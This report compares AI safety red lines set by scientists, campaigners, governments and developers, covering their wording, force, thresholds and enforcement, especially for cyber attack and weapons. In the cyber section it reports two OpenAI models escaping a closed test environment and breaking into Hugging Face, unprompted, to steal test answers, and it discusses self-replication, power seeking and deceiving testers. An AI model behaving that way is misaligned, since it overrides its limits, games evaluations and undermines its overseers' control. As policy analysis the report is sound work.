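# AI safety red lines set by governments and companies: where they overlap and how to compare them

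## What an AI red line is and who has published one

An AI red line is a published limit that an AI system, its developer or its user should not cross. Some red lines concern what people do with AI, such as using it to score citizens on their behaviour. Others concern what a system does or can do, such as copying itself to other computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. Governments have written red lines into law, companies have written them into their own policies, and groups of scientists have proposed them for a future treaty. Most of these documents date from 2023 or later, and their issuers keep revising them.

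Many of the texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies or laboratories that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Usually the developer adds safeguards, which make harm less likely while the model keeps its abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains typical ones: automatic filters that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. These frameworks often use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

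### The five parts of a red line

Two red lines can share a subject and little else. It helps to take each one apart and ask whom it binds, what it forbids, what triggers it, what follows when someone crosses it, and who enforces it. One of the lines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on cyber attack, comes apart like this:

- Whom it binds: OpenAI, and no other developer.
- What it forbids: developing a model further while the safeguards fall short of the standard for this level of danger.
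- What triggers it: a finding that the model can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level "Critical".
- What follows: OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard.
- Who enforces it: OpenAI.

OpenAI has already had to apply this line. In August 2026 it paused work on a model named Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Reaching the Critical level did not by itself put OpenAI over the line. Whether OpenAI crossed it depends on whether the safeguards were good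 enough, which OpenAI itself judges under this framework.

People use "red line" for both conditional commitments and absolute prohibitions, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a conditional commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified point, work will not continue until specified safeguards are in place. An absolute prohibition applies whatever safeguards are added. A ban on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material is absolute, since nobody thinks a good enough filter would make that use acceptable.

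### The Beijing statement

An early list of red lines for advanced AI came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their model was the Cold War, when scientists and governments of hostile states coordinated to avoid nuclear war. They proposed five lines and called the list non-exhaustive:

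- Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
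- Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other red lines depends on the one against deception. Regulators rely mostly on testing to learn whether a system can help with a weapon or copy itself, and those tests are worthless if the system can reliably fool its testers.

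Of the five parts, the statement is strong on what it forbids and thin on most of the others. Every line has "AI system" as its grammatical subject, but an AI system cannot be fined or imprisoned. The duties on people come in a separate roadmap, where IDAIS put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. The triggers are weaker still because they rely mostly on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", none of which is defined numerically. The scientists acknowledged that methods for making the lines testable had yet to be developed, and wrote that these should exist before there was a meaningful risk of anyone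 crossing the lines.

That is much harder for some red lines than for others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses power seeking as the difficult case. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer counts as seeking influence, or whether a system seeks power when it obtains more computing capacity for a harmless task that a user gave it. The post offers a tighter wording, roughly an action that leaves the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, but this still relies on the imprecise word "substantially". Self-replication is easier to define, because copying consists of identifiable actions. For the hard cases, the post recommends drawing one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that definitely is not. Experts would then work through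 cases in the grey area between them until little doubt remained.

### The Global Call

Scientists meeting in Beijing could propose red lines but had no way to get states to adopt them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought states' agreement on such lines. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people signed at the start. Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have now signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

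The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, also signed. So did Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's co-rapporteur for the EU AI Act. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not, so their employees who signed committed only themselves.

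The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' own timetable was more modest, with only treaty talks starting at the end of that year. States would endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

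With less than a month to go, governments have not reached that agreement. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments have moved closer together in two recent documents, though neither is a treaty. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands lists as a diplomatic statement, followed in November.

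The organisers proposed more detailed enforcement than the Beijing scientists did. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. As evidence that rivals can agree on such rules, the organisers cite last century's arms treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. These precedents suggest that who enforces a red line matters most. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, over 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

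### The dispute over vagueness

The Call contains no list of red lines. The campaign gives examples on its website, including AI control of nuclear launch, human impersonation, self-replication, and help with weapons of mass destruction, but notes that it does not endorse any of them in particular.

One critic argued that almost none of the early examples was a red line in the ordinary sense of a point that everyone can see someone cross, after which something drastic happens. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and chatbots already impersonate people. Models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, so there is no natural point at which to stop. A ban on systems that "facilitate" weapons development might already cover models on the market. The critic then made up further lines in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of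 the population. The critic considered these bad policies, but thought a reader could not tell from the Call's wording why they did not belong on the list. The critic also worried that the hundreds of people who had endorsed red lines in general might find out during negotiations that they had endorsed quite different things.

The organisers answered that the breadth was deliberate. The Call was the first step, and the second would be to find the best lines through what the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes as "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They had left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text built around it. They also argued that a line does not need a natural threshold. They gave the example of nuclear plants and aircraft, where regulators can set a maximum chance of catastrophe, say one in 10,000 a year. The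 exact figure is arbitrary, but regulators need to set one and people need to act on it. A treaty could name the dangers and leave the exact thresholds to a technical body, which would update them as the science changed.

This seems to answer the demand for a natural threshold, since an arbitrary line can work well if everyone knows where it is. It does much less to address the worry about the signatures, because agreeing that there should be a threshold is the easy part. The organisers granted that negotiating the actual lines could be painful, and they have since moved some way towards their critic's position. Their example on cyber attacks was originally a single sentence about releasing agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It now includes a minimum list that covers mass credential theft that a novice could carry out, fully autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure, and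 the exploitation of new flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

A second ambiguity, which has had less attention, is whether red lines are absolute or conditional. The organisers define them as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Yet they also say that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to put red lines into practice, and those frameworks consist largely of conditional commitments. They also cite as a precedent the pledge companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A government that took the definition literally would ban some systems outright, whereas under a law built on the precedents, developers could proceed once their safeguards were good enough.

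The organisers report more agreement about the subjects of red lines. They held six workshops in five countries, and the same six subjects came up at every one: CBRN uplift (the extra help a model gives someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But people who attend workshops on red lines are not a random sample, and agreement on subjects does not establish how much danger it takes to trigger a red line in any of them.

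### What makes a red line a good one

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed the Call, and other members of an expert council proposed a test for candidate lines in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. A good line should have three properties:

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against what society accepts.
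- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

They then applied the test to nine example red lines and acknowledged that several fail it. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on the asker's intent and existing knowledge. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries. Discrimination has the same problem, since each legal system protects its own list of groups.

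Few violations would be more obviously unacceptable than crossing the red line on weapons, but that line is unclear. A red line on self-replication is clearer because a copy is easy to recognise, but it also covers harmless cases, such as a program that copies itself inside a closed experiment. Clarity and obvious unacceptability conflict here, and whoever drafts a line has to decide which to give up.

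Even a line that passes on all three counts may be impossible to verify. The World Economic Forum article also requires that compliance take real engineering work, well beyond a filter on the model's output. The OECD post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, says developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay behind a given line, because developers understand too little of how the models work inside. Attackers also search deliberately for prompts that break a safeguard, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests proves little. The post argues that regulators should demand the proof anyway, as they do from the builder of a nuclear plant, and that a developer who cannot supply it should redesign the system. This is much more than the companies' own frameworks require.

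### The texts in force and on the table

Most of the laws and policies that governments and companies have adopted do not use the words "red line". One way they differ is in legal force, though the boundary between binding and voluntary is not always clear. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they are legally bound by commitments they wrote themselves. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

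Companies have responded by writing more than one document. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement. The newer framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU Code singles out. Comparisons of OpenAI's red lines on manipulation with another company's will therefore differ depending on which OpenAI document is used.

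Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its main policy separate from the law. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company leaves the SB 53 definition to separate compliance documents. Since February 2026, the policy has also had separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused might let the least careful ones set the pace. Outsiders can hold the company only to the first list, and some of its entries are goals that Anthropic does not guarantee to meet.

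The United States government has put less in writing than California and New York, the two most active states. In late September 2026, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding", meaning voluntary. A bill known as the Frontier Act and a leaked variant that Anthropic drafted are also under discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the variant was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. If Congress passed something like it, the California and New York rows below might need rewriting.

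Developers revise their policies often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to December 2023, according to Constantin. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai laboratory also revise their policies, so newer versions may have replaced the dated ones in the table.

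| Issuer and text | Date and version | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024; bans apply since February 2025, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Binding | Ban on a list of uses; duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models |
| EU: Code of Practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Risk tiers, and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable |
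| California: SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Binding | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Binding once in effect | Safety and incident-reporting duties close to California's |
| US federal: company accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Promise by AI firms to police themselves |
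| US federal: Frontier Act | Bill under discussion in 2026 | Not law | Proposed federal rules for frontier AI |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Catalogue of risks, including loss of control, with recommended measures |
| China: legislation | Amended Cybersecurity Law in force since January 2026; broader AI legislation in preparation | Binding (Cybersecurity Law) | General commitment by the state to AI risk monitoring and safety supervision |
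| UK: Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety | October 2023 | Guidance | Practices that a developer's safety framework should include |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Binding | Safety duties for models above a set amount of training computation |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 | Binding, without penalties for developers | National AI plan and a duty to cooperate with government |
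| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Voluntary | Capability thresholds, with company plans and industry-wide recommendations side by side |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Voluntary | Capability thresholds in three areas, each tied to safeguards |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Company text written to meet Californian and EU rules | Risk tiers in four areas |
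| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Third version, September 2025 | Voluntary | Critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and misaligned models |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Voluntary | Catastrophic outcomes in cyber attack and in chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Voluntary | Test-based thresholds for malicious use and loss of control |
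| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | First version, July 2025 | Voluntary | Red lines for intolerable risk, with "yellow lines" as early warnings |

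## Uses, behaviours, capabilities and outcomes: what a red line can forbid

The texts in the table above limit different kinds of thing. EU lawmakers ban certain uses of AI, for example, while OpenAI limits its own models' capabilities. Campaigners have mostly used two categories. The World Economic Forum article and the OECD post both separate unacceptable uses by people from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, adds capabilities as a third category. A comparison that includes Californian law also needs a category for outcomes.

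- Use: something that a person or organisation does with AI. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics prohibits social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behaviour, as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* notes.
- Behaviour: something that an AI system does, whether or not anyone asked for it. One of the World Economic Forum examples is that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves.
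- Capability: something that a system could do, even if it never has. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack concerns the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.
- Outcome: harm in the world, such as mass death. California's SB 53 defines the "catastrophic risk" that developers must assess by the deaths or financial damage an event would cause, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

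Most disasters are unplanned, so a government cannot forbid them the way it forbids a use. A red line against an outcome therefore has to impose a duty to foresee the harm and make it less likely.

The four kinds of red line apply at different stages on the way to harm. First a system has a capability, then a person uses it or the system acts on its own, and then people may get hurt. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires someone with a motive and a vulnerable target. A capability line gives the earliest warning, but it also covers models that would never have hurt anyone. An outcome line forbids the harm people actually fear, but once anyone can observe that harm, it is too late to prevent it.

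One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same trade-off, saying that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway self-improvement that people worry about. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory thought crude rules had an offsetting advantage, and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

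Enforcement also differs between uses and behaviours. The World Economic Forum article suggests that governments would usually police uses after the fact, with penalties, as they do other human conduct. For behaviours, they could also set design requirements in advance. Its example is an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request. The user who made the request has done nothing wrong, so punishing users would not solve the problem.

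Small differences in wording can change what kind of red line a statement sets. The IDAIS Beijing statement says that no AI system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval, but that none should "take actions" to increase its power unduly. Read literally, the line on copying limits a capability and the line on power limits a behaviour. A system that could copy itself but never had would cross the Beijing line on copying but comply with the World Economic Forum's. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists its examples on cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, but words them as bans on releasing or deploying certain systems, which would restrict a developer's decision to release a capable model.

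### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and keeps it on its own servers for staff use only. If nobody has used the model to make a pathogen and nobody has died, the company has crossed a red line only if there is one on capabilities at that level, because red lines on uses and outcomes don't yet apply.

It is harder to judge whether a system has crossed a red line on behaviour. One example in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* requires a system to refuse, by design, all requests for help with biological weapons. If the company's testers ask for such help and get it, the model evidently lacks that design. But the example also refers to "unauthorised" users, and the testers have permission, so it is unclear whether the test shows a violation.

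Whether the company has broken a promise is a separate question, because developers apply their capability thresholds at different stages of development and use. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Amazon promises only not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon does not commit to pausing development, and that "deployment" may not include use inside the company, since some of Amazon's wording mentions only public deployment. If internal use is excluded, Amazon could keep the pathogen model for its staff without breaking its promise.

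OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves a similar gap. It applies risk assessments to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. The pathogen model poses a different risk, that a person might misuse it. Keeping the model internal makes misuse less likely, but an employee could still misuse it or a thief could steal it.

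In the second case, a police force runs a model years behind the frontier over its street cameras to follow everyone who passes. This crosses a line on uses, since the UNESCO recommendation rules out mass surveillance. The model is far below the capability thresholds that developers set for frontier models. Nobody has died, so it doesn't cross a line on mass death either.

Whether the police system crosses a red line on behaviour depends on the wording. In the OECD post's example, AI systems must be unable, by design, to conduct public surveillance even when a user instructs them to, and the police system fails that test. The World Economic Forum version forbids only "unauthorized and improper monitoring", and a police force acting under a national law could argue that it was authorised.

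Making the police model less capable would not make it more acceptable. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, studied campaigns against facial recognition and quotes the argument that it is "dangerous when it works and when it doesn't". Errors lead to wrongful arrests, while better accuracy makes surveillance more effective. ARTICLE 19 considers emotion recognition software to be pseudoscience that does not work at all, but argues that its existence still threatens human rights.

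Capability thresholds rest on the assumption that danger grows with ability. This assumption is reasonable for pathogens but mostly wrong for surveillance. So human rights organisations and frontier developers can both campaign for red lines while having quite different systems in mind.

### Absolute prohibitions and conditional commitments

A red line on a use, behaviour, capability or outcome can be absolute, like the ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, or conditional on safeguards. For example, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a mandatory assessment of how AI products aimed at children affect children's rights before release, and monitoring afterwards. A developer that does both may go ahead.

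A ban can have exemptions and still be absolute for everything it covers. San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and several other US cities followed. Some of the city bans ARTICLE 19 examined have exemptions for criminal investigations or missing persons, but adding a safeguard doesn't qualify a use for an exemption. These bans may not cover much, however, and ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule". A moratorium, by contrast, stops a use only temporarily, while people debate whether safeguards could ever be good enough.

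Red lines on uses tend to be absolute, while those on capabilities tend to be conditional. A city can give up facial recognition and do its other work as before. A developer cannot so easily give up a model's skill at finding software flaws, because defenders need that skill as much as attackers do. There are exceptions in both directions. According to The Future Society, the experts in London discussed barring systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities from public release, in wording that made no allowance for safeguards. The cyber example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* prohibits the "uncontrolled" release of dangerous agents, so a developer that controlled the release well enough would comply.

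### Are developers' thresholds red lines at all?

There is a simple argument that most of them are not:

1. A red line marks something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This is the Global Call's own definition.
2. If a developer may pass a limit once it has added safeguards, then the limit permits the thing in some circumstances.
3. Most developers' thresholds are limits of this type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many of the actions in their frameworks as "if-then commitments", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, another post on the OECD's site, describes thresholds as points above which people consider extra mitigations necessary.
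4. Therefore most developers' thresholds are not red lines.

The history of OpenAI's Astra supports the third premise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra broadly two days after confirming that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. At first, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Even at the top threshold, then, OpenAI could continue if it had safeguards in place.

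The first premise is easier to dispute. On a broader definition, a red line is any published limit that a developer should not cross. A conditional commitment does contain such a limit, since OpenAI must never continue past the threshold without adequate safeguards. The argument therefore establishes only that reaching the threshold is not itself a violation. Whether OpenAI has crossed the red line depends on which safeguards count as adequate and who decides.

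A defender of the thresholds can also reply that a condition nobody can yet meet works as a ban. If a developer may not continue without a certain safeguard, and that safeguard does not exist, the developer has to stop. The demand in the OECD post for proof of safe behaviour on essentially all inputs would in effect ban today's language models for now, because their developers probably cannot supply that proof.

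This reply is correct only if the standard is out of reach and does not change. OpenAI's standard for Astra was not far out of reach, and OpenAI set it itself. The company had promised to halt development until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*), and a developer can specify a standard quite quickly.

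The August pause on Astra covered only the activities that did not yet meet stricter new security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). So the condition did delay OpenAI's work, but only part of it and only by weeks.

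OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were adequate. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an advisory group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership takes the final decision. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into harmful cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added automatic filters, monitoring and restricted access, and judged the combined safeguards sufficient. Under the OECD post's standard, it would have had to show that those other layers caught essentially all of the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. A model that met OpenAI's condition could therefore be held back indefinitely under the OECD post's.

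A developer can also change its own standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A rewrite can make a standard stricter, and OpenAI did add monitoring and security requirements that month. In September, however, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but treated full safety cases of the kind used in aviation as an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI had required a full safety case, it might have had to stop training, but it doesn't have to stop for missing an aspiration.

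Finally, even a condition that can't be met bans only the stage it applies to. If Amazon could never find adequate safeguards for a model, its promise would bar it from releasing that model to the public, but not from training a stronger one. The reply therefore works best for a standard that an outside regulator sets, that only the regulator can relax, and that covers development as well as release.

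### One heading, no cases in common

A government might ban people from using AI to break into computers, while a developer sets a threshold on its models' ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. The ban applies to acts and the threshold applies to models, so strictly speaking nothing can be a case of both, even though a table of red lines would list them together under "cyber". If a criminal attacks a hospital with a very capable model, the criminal breaks the ban on the day of the attack. The model reached the threshold months earlier, when the developer finished training it, and would have done so even if the attack had never happened.

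Even if we count more loosely, by incidents, the two can fail to overlap at all. Much AI-assisted crime needs only a weak model, and if the developer's safeguards work, criminals never get to use strong models for attacks. The table below compares three incidents with four possible red lines on cyber attacks, one each for uses, behaviours, capabilities and outcomes.

| Incident | Use: people must not break into computers with AI | Behaviour: AI must not break into computers without permission | Capability: AI must not be able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems | Outcome: AI must not contribute to mass death |
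|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster breaks into email accounts using passwords stolen with a weak model's help | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A very capable model sits in a sealed laboratory | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not crossed | Crossed | Disputed | Not crossed |

The last row is a real incident. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody had told them to. Several experts told Nolan that this looked like the Critical level. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that a plain reading supported this, but noted that OpenAI's definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the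 ones in the breach qualified. The break-in could be observed directly, but judging the models' capability required inferring from one attack what they could do against many other targets.

These kinds of red line are still connected. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. One capability threshold therefore addresses both a use and a behaviour. This is a good reason to have such a threshold, but the threshold is not equivalent to a ban on either.

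### Precedents in arms control and humanitarian law

Jackson and colleagues, who model AI risk, trace red lines to arms control, to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and to the ethics of absolute constraints. Under the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, states prohibit some risks as intolerable in principle instead of managing them. Jackson and colleagues see the same idea in the EU AI Act's category of "unacceptable risk", under which lawmakers ban an application outright.

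But they also count developers' safety frameworks, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as red lines, and these mostly call for mitigation. The landmine treaty bans laying mines even if a state fences them off. The rules on "dual-use research of concern", which Jackson and colleagues mention in passing, are a closer precedent for the frameworks. They cover biological research that has a good purpose but that someone could misapply to cause mass harm. Institutions review such work and can let it go ahead with precautions, which is much closer to what OpenAI and Amazon promise.

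The weapons treaties are also an awkward precedent for red lines on capabilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans stockpiles as well as attacks, so a state can violate it without hurting anyone, much as a developer can cross a capability line with a model it never releases. But a shell full of nerve agent has no peaceful use, so a state loses little outside war by giving it up. A model that finds software flaws is useful to everyone who has software to protect, so a flat ban on that capability would sacrifice much more.

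Touzet and others, whose proposal Jackson and colleagues review, would keep both approaches. Developers would give deterministic guarantees that categorically unacceptable events will not happen, and estimate probabilities for the wider range of risks. An absolute prohibition would then require a guarantee, while a conditional commitment could rest on an estimate that the remaining risk is low enough. Developers of today's language models can attempt the estimates, but if the OECD post is right about what they can prove, they cannot yet give the guarantees.

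## Weapons of mass destruction and cyber attack

Red lines from different issuers are most likely to overlap on biological weapons and cyber attack, because nearly everyone who sets red lines for AI includes both. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven cover biological weapons in some form, and ten cover cyber attack. The EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover both.

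Lawmakers leave much of the decision about where to set red lines to the companies, so the companies' wording matters even where a law applies. Developers that sign the EU Code must define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, but they choose the tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use and also lets them choose those thresholds.

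### Novices, experts and people in between

A model can increase the danger from these weapons by helping someone with little training make a known weapon, or by helping specialists make a new one. OpenAI has a level for each. In the text that METR reproduces, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

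Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy. The threshold for known weapons covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level sets no minimum for the size of the harm. A model that helped a novice with a known but fairly weak chemical agent might therefore cross OpenAI's line but not Anthropic's.

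Anthropic has changed its threshold for new weapons more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It revised this in May 2026, and the current wording doesn't mention states. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which uses the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The current wording is much more specific than "substantially", and outside experts could at least debate whether a given team had managed without such a specialist.

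Neither of OpenAI's two levels covers specialists who want a known weapon, because they are not novices and the weapon is not new. Meta's framework has a separate outcome for them, in which skilled and well-funded people obtain a high-impact biological weapon equivalent to a known one. Microsoft rates some help to an expert with a known threat as only a medium risk. The gap in OpenAI's levels may be small in practice, since a model that useful to specialists might also help novices, but OpenAI's wording does not guarantee this.

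Developers also disagree about who counts as a novice. Microsoft calls someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and has a stricter level for helping low-skilled people. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. A recent biology graduate is therefore a novice to OpenAI and Anthropic, medium-skilled to Microsoft, and too well trained to fall under G42's red line. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources instead, and its red line covers "low to medium resourced actors". That includes an experienced scientist working alone with little money, who is not a novice.

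Governments mostly don't distinguish between helping beginners and helping experts. The EU Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the damage they can do, so it includes both groups. California's SB 53 covers giving anyone "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The RAISE Act is similar, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, found CBRN risks in all the US state bills it examined. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that extremists and terrorists might gain the knowledge to make and use such weapons. The IDAIS scientists referred only to "actors", which also includes governments.

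xAI measures something else. Its August 2025 framework sets a maximum share of restricted requests that a deployed model may answer, fewer than one in 20, whoever is asking. A very capable model with good filters can pass this test, while a much weaker model with poor filters fails it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI define each threat by the setting in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. Under their framework, who receives the help depends on the scenario.

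### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Several developers have no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons in their main policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's framework have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons only. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered all four kinds of weapon, but the current version covers only chemical and biological ones. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon cover all four. The Chinese government's framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as missiles.

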